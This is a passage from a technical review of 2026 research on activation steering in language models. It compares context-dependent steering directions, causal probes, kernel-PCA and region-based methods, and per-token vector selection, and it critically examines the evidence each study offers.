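where JᵀFr is the gradient of the concept's total probability and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by the inverse of G makes v* the direction with the most concept gain per unit of overall change in the output. The small constant λ keeps the calculation numerically stable.

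In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly at right angles. They became more similar in later layers, and more similar than the directions for different concepts, but their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. Each direction is computed from the derivatives at one activation rather than averaged over noisy pairs, so the low similarity is not due to the kind of sampling noise that affects fitted vectors.

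A transfer test measured how well the best direction from one context aligned in another. The score was this alignment divided by that of the second context's own best direction, so a transferred direction that worked equally well would score 1. In early layers, transferred directions scored below 0.1 on average. The score rose with depth but never exceeded about 0.4.

### When one factor is low

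Shafran and Geva then measured how much each factor matters in ordinary text. They took 16,000 passages of web text, each 256 tokens long, and added each concept's difference-in-means vector at one of the last eight positions. For each factor, they compared cases in the top quarter with cases in the bottom quarter, which gives eight combinations of high and low across the factors.

The vectors strongly promoted their concepts only when all three factors were high. Low capacity alone reduced the effect by 84 percent, and low responsiveness alone reduced it by 95 percent. When only alignment was low, the average effect could become negative, meaning that adding a concept's vector suppressed the concept. When all three were low, the effect was nearly zero.

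These results follow partly from the definition of the three factors, whose product is the first-order effect. If a small push has negative alignment, it must reduce the concept's probability. The experiment also shows that the first-order approximation describes real pushes well enough to sort them, and that unfavourable combinations of factors are common in normal text. Cases with exactly one low factor made up 26 to 31 percent of those in the comparison.

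The three failures need different fixes. If capacity is low, steering more strongly or at another position may help. Low responsiveness is a problem with the context, so changing the prompt is more promising than changing the vector. Low alignment needs a different direction, which is the idea behind steering methods that adapt to the input.

Choosing which positions to steer helps even when the vector stays the same. In a further test, for each new token, Shafran and Geva computed a vector's expected first-order effect at every position of the text so far and steered only the quarter of positions with the highest values. Compared with steering a random quarter, this raised the score for concept and fluency in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44 percent on average. Steering the quarter with the lowest values reduced the score by 15.5 percent. The method requires extra derivative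 calculations for every generated token, which partly offsets the low computation that makes steering attractive.

### Causal probes

Shafran and Geva's causal probe applies the same idea with less compute. It is a linear probe that can only use directions with high capacity. To fit it, they average the matrix G over the training examples, keep up to 128 of its leading eigenvectors, and restrict the probe's weights to the span of those eigenvectors.

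They tested it by steering 50-token continuations of 16 neutral openings. A language model judged whether the concept appeared and whether the text was fluent, and the score was the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. They chose each steering strength using different openings from those used for scoring.

| Model | Median improvement in steering over an ordinary probe |
|---|---|
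| Gemma | 118% |
| Qwen | 57% |
| Mistral | 23% |
| Llama | 17% |

The causal probe detected concepts almost as well as the ordinary probe, with a median accuracy of 90.4 percent against 93.8 percent. So ordinary probes rely partly on directions that help to recognise a concept but hardly influence the model's output.

Causal probes often steered only about as well as difference-in-means vectors, which need no derivatives, so for steering they mostly fix a weakness of ordinary probes. A causal probe also uses the same direction in every context. Because G is an average over contexts, the restriction excludes directions that rarely affect the output, but it does not correct the vector in contexts where the vector is misaligned. Causal probes are most useful to an operator who wants one vector for both detection and steering.

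### Different vectors with the same effect

The low cosines may not mean that the vectors have different effects. If most directions barely affect the output, two vectors can point in very different directions and still do the same thing. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument formally. Suppose v₀ is a direction with no first-order effect, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v₀ to a steering vector changes its direction without changing its effect. Whenever such directions exist, infinitely many vectors have the same effect, and the model's behaviour is not enough to determine which one is "true", a problem called non-identifiability.

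By this argument, a concept could have the same effective direction in two contexts, with a different inert part added in each. The cosine similarity between the two measured directions would then be low, which would look like rotation.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments support this less well than their algebra does. They built steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then added a random vector at right angles to each. Trait scores changed by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. But the added vectors had length 1, and the researchers did not rescale the steering vectors. These may have been much longer, in which case the additions barely altered them.

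When they made the added vector as long as the steering vector, it moved the logits 54 to 105 percent as far as the steering vector had. The added direction therefore affects the model's output, even if a politeness classifier misses the change. They point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length moved the logits further still, and that the added vector's shift was 0.47 to 0.73 times as large as this one. However, the distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times their length, so a model that responded equally to every direction would already give a ratio of 0.71. The five ratios for Qwen are between 0.67 and 0.73.

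They also compared the difference in means with a vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores of the steered texts differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This result is striking if both vectors steer well, but the comparison doesn't include how far either moved the trait from its unsteered level, so the scores could also be similar because neither vector had much effect.

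Still, the objection is sound, and Shafran and Geva's results strengthen it. If about 1 percent of the dimensions have most of the influence on the output, two vectors can differ greatly in the other dimensions without changing it much. A low cosine between them is therefore weak evidence on its own that their effects differ.

The transfer test resolves much of this because it compares the directions' effects instead of their angles. If two best directions differed only by a component that has no effect in the receiving context, the transferred direction would change the logits in the same way as that context's own direction and would score 1. The scores are at most 0.4, so the difference between the directions affects the output.

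It leaves open whether some third vector would work in both contexts. Because J differs between contexts, a component that has no effect in one may have an effect in the other. Several directions may therefore be equally good in the first context, and some of them may carry over better than the one that Shafran and Geva's formula gives. Their definition of "best" can also make the best directions almost opposite when the concept's gradients are almost identical. Suppose a step along the first coordinate changes the output a hundred times as much as an equal step along the second, and the concept's gradient is proportional to (1, 0.01) in context A and to (1, −0.01) in context B. If λ is negligible, dividing by the squared capacities gives best directions of (1, 100) and (1, −100). Each scores 0 in the other context, but the vector (1, 0) keeps 71 percent of the best possible alignment in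 both.

This extreme case was built to show that two specialised directions can transfer poorly to each other's contexts even when a decent shared direction exists. Nobody has shown that real models resemble it. The same pattern appears in a simple calculation. If every local direction is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part twice as long, any two of them have a cosine of 0.2, while the shared part has a cosine of 0.45 with each. To find out whether a real model has a decent shared direction, one would score the best single compromise vector in every context and compare it with the directions borrowed from other contexts.

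### What averaging over contexts recovers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which looks for this shared part by averaging the Jacobian over a thousand prompts and over the positions within them. This gives one direction per layer for each token in the vocabulary, which represents the model's general tendency to produce that token now or later. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the Jacobian from one prompt mixes this general tendency with the particular use of the concept in that prompt, and that averaging separates them.

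In Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5, the averaged directions revealed intermediate thoughts that never appeared in the text, such as the recognition of a bug in a piece of code. If a concept's effect were completely different in every context, the average would be close to zero and could not reveal these thoughts.

The Jacobian lens favours concepts that have a stable direction, so its results don't show that most concepts have one. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the lens preferentially picks up directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. An averaged direction can therefore work even when the best directions in individual contexts have low cosine similarity to each other, because the lens picks up the concepts, or the parts of concepts, that those contexts share.

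Researchers can also average over smaller groups of activations. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian within each one, on the grounds that a global average mixes positions where the model is doing very different things. This approach treats a direction's effect as roughly constant within a cluster but allows it to differ between clusters, a compromise between using one direction everywhere and computing a new one at every token.

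The lens work is also a reason for caution about the near-right angles in early layers, the most extreme of Shafran and Geva's results. Gurnee and colleagues found that the readouts were noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) made the early readouts clearer by changing how the derivatives pass back through the network. Derivatives through many layers may therefore exaggerate how much a concept's effect varies in early layers. The low cosines in later layers are less susceptible to this problem.

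### Words, contexts and large pushes

A critic could fairly say that the word lists are the most worrying part of the design. A token counts as expressing a concept if it occurs in the concept's completions and never in the neutral ones. With only a few hundred one-sentence completions of each kind, some words will get onto a list by accident. For example, if one sentence about trust mentions a bridge and no neutral sentence does, "bridge" counts as expressing trust.

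Even with a perfect word list, the best direction can change between contexts because the words are not interchangeable. For geographic locations, the best way to raise the list's total probability may be to promote "Paris" in one sentence and "river" in another, depending on which already has some probability. Grammar also matters, since a noun may fit where a verb does not. The best direction can therefore change even if the model represents places the same way throughout. Running the transfer test on one-word concepts, like "green" in the boxes example, would show how much of the rotation comes from these differences between words.

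The cosine and transfer tests also use only neutral texts. Shafran and Geva chose them because even random directions tend to align with a concept in texts that already express it. Neutral texts are suitable for measuring how to introduce a concept, but they provide little evidence about texts where the concept is already present, which are the ones a monitor has to recognise.

v* describes how later layers respond to a change in the activations, and that response can vary between contexts even when the model encodes the concept along the same direction in all of them. The results are therefore strong evidence about steering but only indirect evidence about probes.

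Finally, all three factors describe very small pushes. The close match between predicted and measured KL divergence suggests that the approximation holds over a useful range of strengths, but that comparison tested only how much the output changes, not whether the change favours the right words. A strong push moves the activation to a point where J is different, and the best direction may differ there too.

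### A linear map for one input, and directions that drift

In the extreme case, every input has its own linear map. Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* constructs these maps using the fact that each operation in many transformers has the form A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. Freezing all these matrices at their values for one text makes the whole forward pass linear. For models up to Qwen 3 14B, the resulting map reproduced the output vector for that text with a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

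Such precision is possible even when the model is not linear nearby. Take the function x², written as x times x. If we freeze the first factor at 3, we get the linear map "multiply by 3", which correctly gives 9 at x = 3. At 3.1 it gives 9.3, while the true value is 9.61, because the map has a slope of 3 and the true slope at 3 is 6. Golden notes that the model's linear map is also accurate only at the exact input, and that each new text needs its own. We therefore can't infer from an exact linear description of one forward pass whether a steering vector will work on the next text.

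Directions can also change as a model trains. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, studied this mostly for directions in a model's weights. They trained small models on several tasks, overtrained them on one until they got worse at another, and then retrained them briefly to recover the lost skill. At any moment, the directions useful for recovery spanned only a few dimensions, but those directions changed substantially within 100 training steps. Directions measured before recovery missed most of the path it took. In adapters for GPT-2 models, the directions of the first few recovery steps captured much more, together covering 77 percent of the total change.

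The connection to steering is preliminary. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, a single training step shifted the activations in a direction that had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with a steering vector built from true and false statements. Because of this overlap, a steering vector fitted before fine-tuning may need refitting afterwards, but Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko did not test that.

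## Choosing the steering direction by region, or along a curve

If the best direction for a concept changes between contexts, as Shafran and Geva's transfer test suggests, a method that takes the activation's location into account should steer better than one fixed vector. Several methods from 2026 do this, and most beat a fixed vector on at least some tasks. But a more flexible method can also do better because it has more parameters and settings to tune, or because it uses a better vector length (covered in a later section). A clean test would keep the length the same and change only the direction.

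### A curve with known positions

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a clean test. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution, so each activation could be matched to a known mean and standard deviation. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a smooth curve.

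They then steered activations from a mean of 300 towards 500. The ordinary method follows the straight line between the average activations for 300 and 700. With this method, the predicted spread had grown well beyond 100 by the time the predicted mean reached 500. Steering along a curve fitted through the average activations for intermediate means shifted the predicted mean while mostly keeping the spread.

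This comparison is at the same resulting mean, so a better-chosen steering strength can't explain the difference. But the curved method uses the intermediate means as well as the endpoints, while the straight line uses only the endpoints. A second version, which builds the path from probe weights, kept the spread stable only between about 300 and 500.

The probing results are less clear. A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 did worse the further the researchers moved it along the curve, which they attributed to curvature. But with a fixed threshold, accuracy would drop even on a straight line, because means of 400 and 450 both lie above a cutoff between 300 and 350. AUROC would have avoided this problem.

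Sarfati and colleagues note that their results cover only numerical settings. Most concepts people want to steer, such as honesty, have no known scale on which to place the activations.

### Curveball steering

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary behaviours, where the curve is unknown. It uses kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA), which implicitly adds new coordinates to the activations and then finds the directions of greatest variation. For a polynomial kernel of degree 2, the new coordinates are products of pairs of the original ones. A straight step in this larger space usually corresponds to a curved path in activation space.

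The method works as follows:

1. Collect activations with and without the behaviour, and use kernel PCA with degree 2 or 3 to give each one 20 new coordinates.
2. Average the new coordinates within each group, and let ẑ be the unit vector from the "without" average to the "with" average.
3. For each new token, compute the activation's new coordinates, φ(h), and add αẑ.
4. Map the result back to activation space.
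5. Add back the residual, the part of the original activation that the 20 coordinates did not capture.

If ψ is the approximate map back, the steered activation is

h' = ψ(φ(h) + αẑ) + [h − ψ(φ(h))]

The same step αẑ can move different activations in different directions and by different amounts. For example, if the only new coordinate were x², adding 1 to it would move x from 1 to 1.41, but from 3 to only 3.16.

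The baseline was a difference-in-means vector scaled to length 1. The researchers tested both methods on four multiple-choice behaviours and four tones of free text, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. The first four rows of the table show the largest rise in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. The last four show the rise in a language model's rating of the tone, out of 100.

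| Behaviour or tone | Llama, Curveball | Llama, fixed vector | Phi, Curveball | Phi, fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
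| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, but only three of the eight for tone, with one tie.

Each score is the highest over a range of steering strengths, but the two methods' strengths are on different scales. One unit is a push of length 1 for the fixed vector and a step of length 1 in the kernel coordinates for Curveball, so the comparison does not match how far the methods move the activation. On Phi, the fixed vector barely affected any multiple-choice behaviour. It may have needed a stronger push, although fixed vectors for tone had a strong effect on the same model.

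Curveball also varies the length of its push between inputs. For three of the multiple-choice behaviours, the push tended to be longer when an activation was further from its partner with the behaviour (rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54). The correlation was −0.42 for corrigibility and between −0.002 and 0.14 for the four tones. Raval and colleagues suggest using this correlation to predict when Curveball will beat a fixed vector. A comparison with a fixed direction whose strength varies with the input would show how much of the gain comes from the curved path, but this baseline is missing.

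### What the evidence for curvature measures

Part of the evidence for Curveball is a direct measurement of curvature. A geodesic is the shortest path along a surface between two points. On a flat surface it is a straight line, and on a curved one it is longer than the straight line through the surrounding space, so the ratio of the two lengths is a natural measure of curvature.

To estimate the surface, Raval and colleagues trained several variational autoencoders, networks that compress each activation to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. For each behaviour, they took 500 random pairs of activations and divided the geodesic length between the two activations by the straight-line distance. Many ratios were far above 1, and they differed between behaviours.

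The geodesic length is measured in activation space, but the straight-line distance is measured between the compressed vectors, so the two lengths are in different units. If the reconstruction multiplied every compressed vector by 10, the surface would be flat, but the ratio would be 10 instead of 1. Dividing by the straight-line distance between the reconstructed activations would fix this.

Even if activations do lie along a curve, the concept's direction may be the same everywhere. Suppose the activations without the concept lie along a curve because their topics differ, and adding the concept always moves them by the same vector u. The activations with the concept then lie along an identical curve shifted by u, so u is exactly the right steering vector at every point.

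A simulation gives cleaner evidence, but it has a similar problem with scale. The researchers placed two groups of points on a sphere and increased the curvature from 0.1 to 20. The fixed vector and Curveball did about equally well at low curvature, but the fixed vector pushed points far off the sphere once curvature passed about 8. However, the sphere's radius was 10 divided by the curvature, so it shrank from 100 to 0.5 while the steering strengths stayed between 0 and 20, and the same push overshoots a small sphere by far more. In this simulation, Curveball also mapped steered points back to weighted averages of training points, which largely prevents overshooting at any curvature.

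In the most relevant experiment, the researchers looked for different directions within one behaviour. They clustered the corrigibility dataset's negative activations, then computed a separate difference-in-means vector for each cluster and its matching positives. These vectors pointed well away from the vector for the whole dataset and formed distinct groups.

Rotation would produce this pattern, but so could the effect of the answer letters, if the clusters separate questions whose matching answer is A from those whose matching answer is B. Raval and colleagues report that the clustering was generally clearer for the multiple-choice behaviours than for the tones, which have no answer letters.

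They also ran this analysis on Llama, where the fixed vector beat Curveball on corrigibility by 21 points to 17. So the main example of region-dependent directions comes from a case where adapting the steering to them did not help. Steering held-out inputs with the cluster vectors would be a more direct test.

### Activation space as thousands of regions

Shafran and colleagues start from the activation space as a whole instead of one behaviour. Their model, a mixture of factor analysers, describes each activation in region k as

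h = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Here μₖ is the region's centre, and the ten columns of Wₖ are the main directions in which activations vary around it. The vector z gives the activation's position along those directions. An activation's region is the one most likely to have produced it, given each region's shape and how common it is.

The researchers fitted models with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, without concept labels. Some regions covered a single word in different contexts, and others covered a theme such as film genres. Related regions were often close together. In the models with 8,000 regions, 61 percent of sampled regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

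They compared this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of directions from one large dictionary shared by all inputs. When each part of an activation's description was weighted by its length, judges found 96 percent of the region model's description interpretable, against 29 percent for the autoencoders. However, the tests differed, as annotators judged the region model's local part by whether nearby activations shared a theme, while a language model compared the autoencoders' existing feature descriptions with the text.

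A benchmark of causal variables is more informative about the premise. It tests whether replacing part of an activation changes one fact, such as a city's continent, as intended. The region model beat sparse autoencoders on all eight combinations of task and language model, but it lost on six of them to distributed alignment search, a supervised method that finds one linear subspace for all inputs. On Gemma, the scores for continent were 86 for the region model, 72 for the autoencoder and 84 for the single subspace. For the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, the scores were 80, 65 and 92, in the same order. Regions therefore describe these variables well, but a single global subspace often does too, at least when labels are available to find it.

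Using only the region centres, without the local directions, barely changed the geographical scores on Gemma but cut the multiple-choice score from 80 to 39, so the local directions matter much more for some variables than for others.

For steering, Shafran and colleagues move the activation part of the way to a chosen centre:

h' = (1 − α)h + αμₖ = h + α(μₖ − h)

As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation moves from its original position to the centre. It can't overshoot, but it loses a fraction α of its original content. The baselines instead add a vector to the activation. The researchers tried 15 strengths for every method and reported the best combined score for concept and fluency. Steering towards centres roughly doubled the median score of sparse autoencoders on Gemma and raised it by about a third on Llama, except at one Llama layer. It also beat difference-in-means vectors in most settings.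 Prompting and ReFT-r1, a supervised method that learns one direction per concept, scored higher than steering towards centres.

Steering towards a place worked here, but the experiment doesn't test whether the best direction depends on the starting region. Every text began with the same words, "I think that", and the intervention did not use the local directions in Wₖ. The target concepts also differed, since the region model steered towards its own regions' themes while the autoencoders and difference-in-means vectors used the autoencoders' features. Shafran and colleagues ran ablations comparing vector addition with other interventions, which makes an unfair baseline less likely. Still, increasing the number of regions from 1,000 to 32,000 brought no consistent gain, although finer regions ought to help if the benefit came from describing the local geometry more precisely.

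### Picking a vector for each token

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, come closest to isolating the choice of direction in ordinary language tasks. Their method works on the outputs of attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. For each head, it does the following:

1. Sort the positive activations into between two and six clusters, and the negative activations into the same number.
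2. Pair each negative cluster with one positive cluster. Each pair gives a vector from the negative centre to the positive one.
3. Of all possible pairings, keep the one whose vectors are most similar to each other.
4. At each token, choose one of these vectors based on the current activation, and add it.

Step 3 matters because the clusters may differ in topic as well as concept. Suppose the negative centres are (0, 0) and (0, 4), and the positive ones are (3, 0) and (3, 4). Pairing them straight across gives the difference vector (3, 0) twice, with a cosine of 1. Pairing them crosswise gives (3, 4) and (3, −4), which have a cosine of −0.28 and would both change the topic too.

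Step 4 can use either of two rules. The "nearest-cluster" rule finds the closest centre, positive or negative, and uses the vector from its pair. The "min-perp" rule uses the vector with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation, so that steering changes the activation's direction as little as possible.

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two language models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative, and the main score combines the two judgments. The researchers tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They tuned the settings on four fifths of the questions and scored the answers to the remaining fifth, repeating this five times. The table averages the scores over the six models.

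| Method | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.60 |
| One vector per head (inference-time intervention) | 0.66 |
| One vector at one layer (contrastive activation addition) | 0.66 |
| The same linear edit for every input (spectral editing) | 0.71 |
| IDEEA, nearest-cluster | 0.73 |
| IDEEA, min-perp | 0.75 |
| IDEEA without the pairing step | 0.70 |
| IDEEA without the pairing step, cluster numbers chosen separately | 0.66 |

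Inference-time intervention is the best comparison for IDEEA, because it steers heads chosen in the same way and has the same range of strengths. IDEEA also tunes the number of clusters, which gives it five times as many settings to choose from, but scoring on held-out questions limits how much this helps.

The last two rows are the most useful control for flexibility. Without the pairing step, the method can combine any positive cluster with any negative cluster, which allows up to 36 vectors per head instead of six. This version did worse than nearest-cluster on all six models. Letting the numbers of positive and negative clusters differ brought the average down to that of a single vector. More freedom alone therefore doesn't produce the gain. But the restriction that helps favours similar vectors, which suggests that the clusters share much of the useful direction.

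The gain over a single vector also varies by model. Min-perp raised the score from 0.51 to 0.79 on Llama 2 7B and from 0.68 to 0.82 on Llama 3 8B, but it was slightly worse on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Spectral editing beat both versions of IDEEA on two of the six models.

Min-perp did better than the single vector per head on only one of the two parts of the score, informativeness. Averaged over the models, 85 percent of answers were informative with min-perp and 76 percent with the single vector, while 90 percent were true with either method. Choosing a vector for each token therefore mainly avoided empty answers such as "I have no comment", which count as true. Wang and colleagues suggest that truthful answers occupy several regions, one of which contains refusals, and that a single vector easily pushes everything into that region.

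This explanation is plausible, but the ablations don't isolate it, because every version still chooses vectors based on the input. Assigning the same paired vectors to inputs at random would show whether the choice matters. If random assignment worked equally well, the benefit would have to come from something else, such as the vectors' lengths or the variety between heads.

### A learned shift, and fixed directions that overlap

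*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trains small additions to the weights of the model's attention layers, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses. These additions stay fixed after training, but attention depends on the text, so their effect on the activations changes with the context and the method needs no separate regions.

Jafari and colleagues compared the average shift that MetaSteer caused with the concept's fixed contrastive activation addition vector, for 150 concepts and six models. The two were more similar for broad changes, such as the language or format of the output, and less similar for concepts such as argument framing. They acknowledge that a low cosine similarity does not rule out some other fixed direction. The average shift is also a single vector, and two fixed vectors can differ even if neither needs to change with the context. To measure context dependence,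 one would compare the shifts on individual inputs with their average.

MetaSteer often steered better than the strongest reference method, which on one benchmark was prompting. On a scale of 0 to 2, the combined score for concept, instruction-following and fluency rose from 0.97 to 1.62 for Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 1.53 to 1.59 for Qwen3-4B. These comparisons don't separate the effect of a context-dependent shift from that of training extra weights on thousands of preferences.

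The effect of steering can also vary between inputs even when every concept has a fixed direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a space with d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to each other. If there are more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap, and steering one concept also changes others.

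In this account, each input has a central axis from its current activation to one that expresses the concept. A steering vector usually points somewhat away from this axis. Some sideways directions, the "sensitive sectors", help the concept appear, while others delay or suppress it. Which ones help depends on the mixture of concepts in the input, which cannot be determined from the axis. For example, if three concept directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, adding equal amounts of all three leaves the total unchanged, so very different mixtures can have the same total.

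In tests with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat, shrinking the sideways part of a steering vector kept the text coherent at higher strengths, but the concept also needed higher strengths to appear. In Gemma, the similarity of inputs' axes had essentially no correlation (−0.034) with the similarity of the strengths they needed.

If that result holds generally, sorting inputs by the direction they need would not make steering reliable. The result is weak evidence, though, because the strength at which a judge first detects a concept is a noisy measure, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. Gao and colleagues still offer an alternative explanation to rotation, because overlapping fixed directions would also make one vector work well on some inputs and badly on others.

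### Inputs far from every region

All of these methods learn their regions or curves from calibration data, so, like a fixed vector, they may not work on inputs that differ from that data. Most of them have no built-in way to detect such inputs.

In the region model of Shafran and colleagues, the probability of one region can even rise as an activation moves away from all the data used to fit the model. Take two equally common regions on a line, with centres at 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. An activation at 1.5 has a 73 percent chance of belonging to the second region. At 20, the odds in favour of the second region are e³⁸ to 1, even though the activation is 18 standard deviations from that region's centre. This happens because the probabilities must add up to 1 and depend only on how well each region fits the activation relative to the others.

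The missing information is in the model's total likelihood, which is extremely low for an activation at 20. An operator could switch off steering when the likelihood falls below some threshold. Without such a check, steering towards a centre has its largest effect on the least familiar inputs. With α at one half, an activation 20 units from the centre moves 10 units, while one 2 units away moves only 1.

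IDEEA's push comes from a short list of stored vectors, so it does not grow with distance. But the nearest-cluster rule always picks a cluster, even when the closest one is far away. Wang and colleagues note that the method itself creates some unfamiliar activations, because steering early heads changes the inputs to later ones, whose clusters come from unsteered text. In one encouraging test on new data, they built vectors from one safety dataset and took malicious prompts from another. Llama 3 8B gave safe responses 85 percent of the time with the nearest-cluster rule, compared with 79 percent with a single vector per head and 74 percent without steering. Min-perp did no better than the single vector.

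Curveball's effect on an unusual input depends on how the input is unusual. Kernel PCA uses an activation only through its dot products with the training activations, so any part at right angles to all of them goes into the residual and has no effect on the push. If the activation is extreme along familiar directions, the push depends on the map back to activation space, and Raval and colleagues describe two. The first is a weighted average. As the activation gets more extreme, the closest training activation eventually gets nearly all the weight both before and after the step, so the push shrinks to almost nothing. The second is a regression, which has no such limit. With a polynomial kernel, its predictions can grow quickly outside the training data, and the push may become very large.

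MetaSteer does not use regions, so an input cannot fall outside them. Its tests on unseen concepts and new benchmarks are some evidence that it generalises, but nothing in its design limits its effect on an unusual input.

In the two-dimensional example with regions A, B and C, a method that had learned A and B would use the right vector in both, so cancellation would no longer halve the push. In the unseen region C, it would still have to use one of those two vectors. A's vector would have no effect on the concept there, and B's would move the activation 0.87 backwards, exactly as far as the averaged vector does when scaled to the same length.

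## When a single vector is enough

A steering vector can fail because its direction is wrong for the input, or because it is added at the wrong layer or with the wrong strength. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that poor choices of layer and strength explain much of the variation in steering results. ("Rank-1" steering uses one fixed vector.) In their view, a useful single vector often exists, but the settings at which it works are hard to find.

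### Searching for a layer and a strength

The study covered 20 concepts, most of them styles or fixations, such as humour, hedging and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions. The model answered every question under both instructions of each pair, and its activations were averaged over each whole response. This gave 500 activation differences per concept at each layer, and the steering vector is the average of these differences.

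To guess which layers are worth trying, Robertson and colleagues look at a different position, the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They compute the average cosine over all pairs of the 500 differences there and call it prompt-boundary alignment. Braun and colleagues used a similar measure, directional agreement, to compare behaviours at one layer, whereas Robertson and colleagues use theirs to compare layers. Steering more often brought out the concept strongly at layers with high alignment.

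The search itself works as follows:

1. An optimiser picks a layer and one of nine strengths between 0.5 and 4.5.
2. The steered model answers 100 new questions.
3. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for the concept, and again for coherence.
4. The mean of the two ratings, averaged over the questions, is the utility of that setting.
5. The optimiser uses the result to choose the next setting, for 50 trials in all.

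The researchers ran this on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. When the optimiser could choose any layer, it took 13.7 trials on average to get within 5 percent of the best utility it eventually found. Restricting it to the 15 layers with the highest alignment cut this to 8.2 trials, a reduction of 39.8 percent. The restriction changed the best utility by only 0.16 points on average, but it noticeably lowered it for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case.

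On Llama, the best layer ranged from 5 to 45 across concepts and the best strength from 1 to 4.5, so a study that steers every concept at one layer can easily underrate some of them. Some vectors also had flaws that were easy to fix. For the Golden Gate Bridge on Gemma 3 27B, a few activation differences were roughly ten times as long as the others and dominated the average. Scaling every difference to the same length before averaging raised the best utility by 6.5 points.

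Each trial took about five minutes, so the full search of 50 trials takes around four hours per concept. That is manageable for someone who wants to deploy one vector, but slow for someone comparing hundreds of concepts.

### Granularity: how far the direction changes between questions

Even after the search, some concepts steered better than others. On Gemma 3 27B, the best utility ranged from 74 for apathy to 93 for a professional tone. Robertson and colleagues explain part of this with a measure they call concept granularity:

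G = γ / A

Here A is the average cosine over all pairs of differences, and γ is the average over only the pairs from the same question. Suppose the cosine is typically 0.6 within a question and 0.4 between questions. Fewer than 1 percent of all pairs share a question, so A is also about 0.4 and G is 1.5. If G is well above 1, different instructions agree on a direction for each question, but that direction changes between questions.

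Across the 60 combinations of model and concept, granularity correlated with the number of trials needed (0.44) and with the best utility (−0.46), accounting for only about a fifth of the variation in each. Narrow concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a habit of inserting numbers, tended to have higher granularity than broad ones such as hedging.

The values are rather low. Even for the concept with the highest value, 1.30, the cosines between questions were roughly three quarters of those within questions. On Gemma 3 27B, half of the concepts had a granularity below 1, which rotation between questions can't produce. A likely reason is that two differences from the same question always come from different instruction pairs, while a fifth of the comparisons between questions involve the same instruction pair. If different instruction pairs give different directions, this lowers γ more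 than A. A low granularity may therefore indicate either a stable direction or inconsistent instructions.

### Evidence in the same study that the direction varies

Robertson and colleagues also split the variation among the 500 differences by source. On average, the question accounted for 42 percent, the instruction pair for 16 percent, and the particular combination of the two for the other 42 percent. They conclude that the concept's direction really does differ between questions and that no single vector works for all of them.

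This is in tension with their main thesis. The two claims are compatible only if "useful" means working well on average, which a vector can do without being right for every question.

They then tried to build better vectors for eight concepts on Gemma 3 27B. Giving less weight to inconsistent instruction pairs raised the utility by 0.1 points, dropping the least consistent pair lowered it by 0.7, and steering along the main axis on which the questions differed lowered it by 18.8. These results do not confirm the researchers' conclusion that no way of constructing a single vector can remove the effect of the question, because none of the three methods was a search for the best compromise between questions. The first two only changed the weight of the instructions, which matter little anyway, and the third used the direction in which questions differ instead of one that they share.

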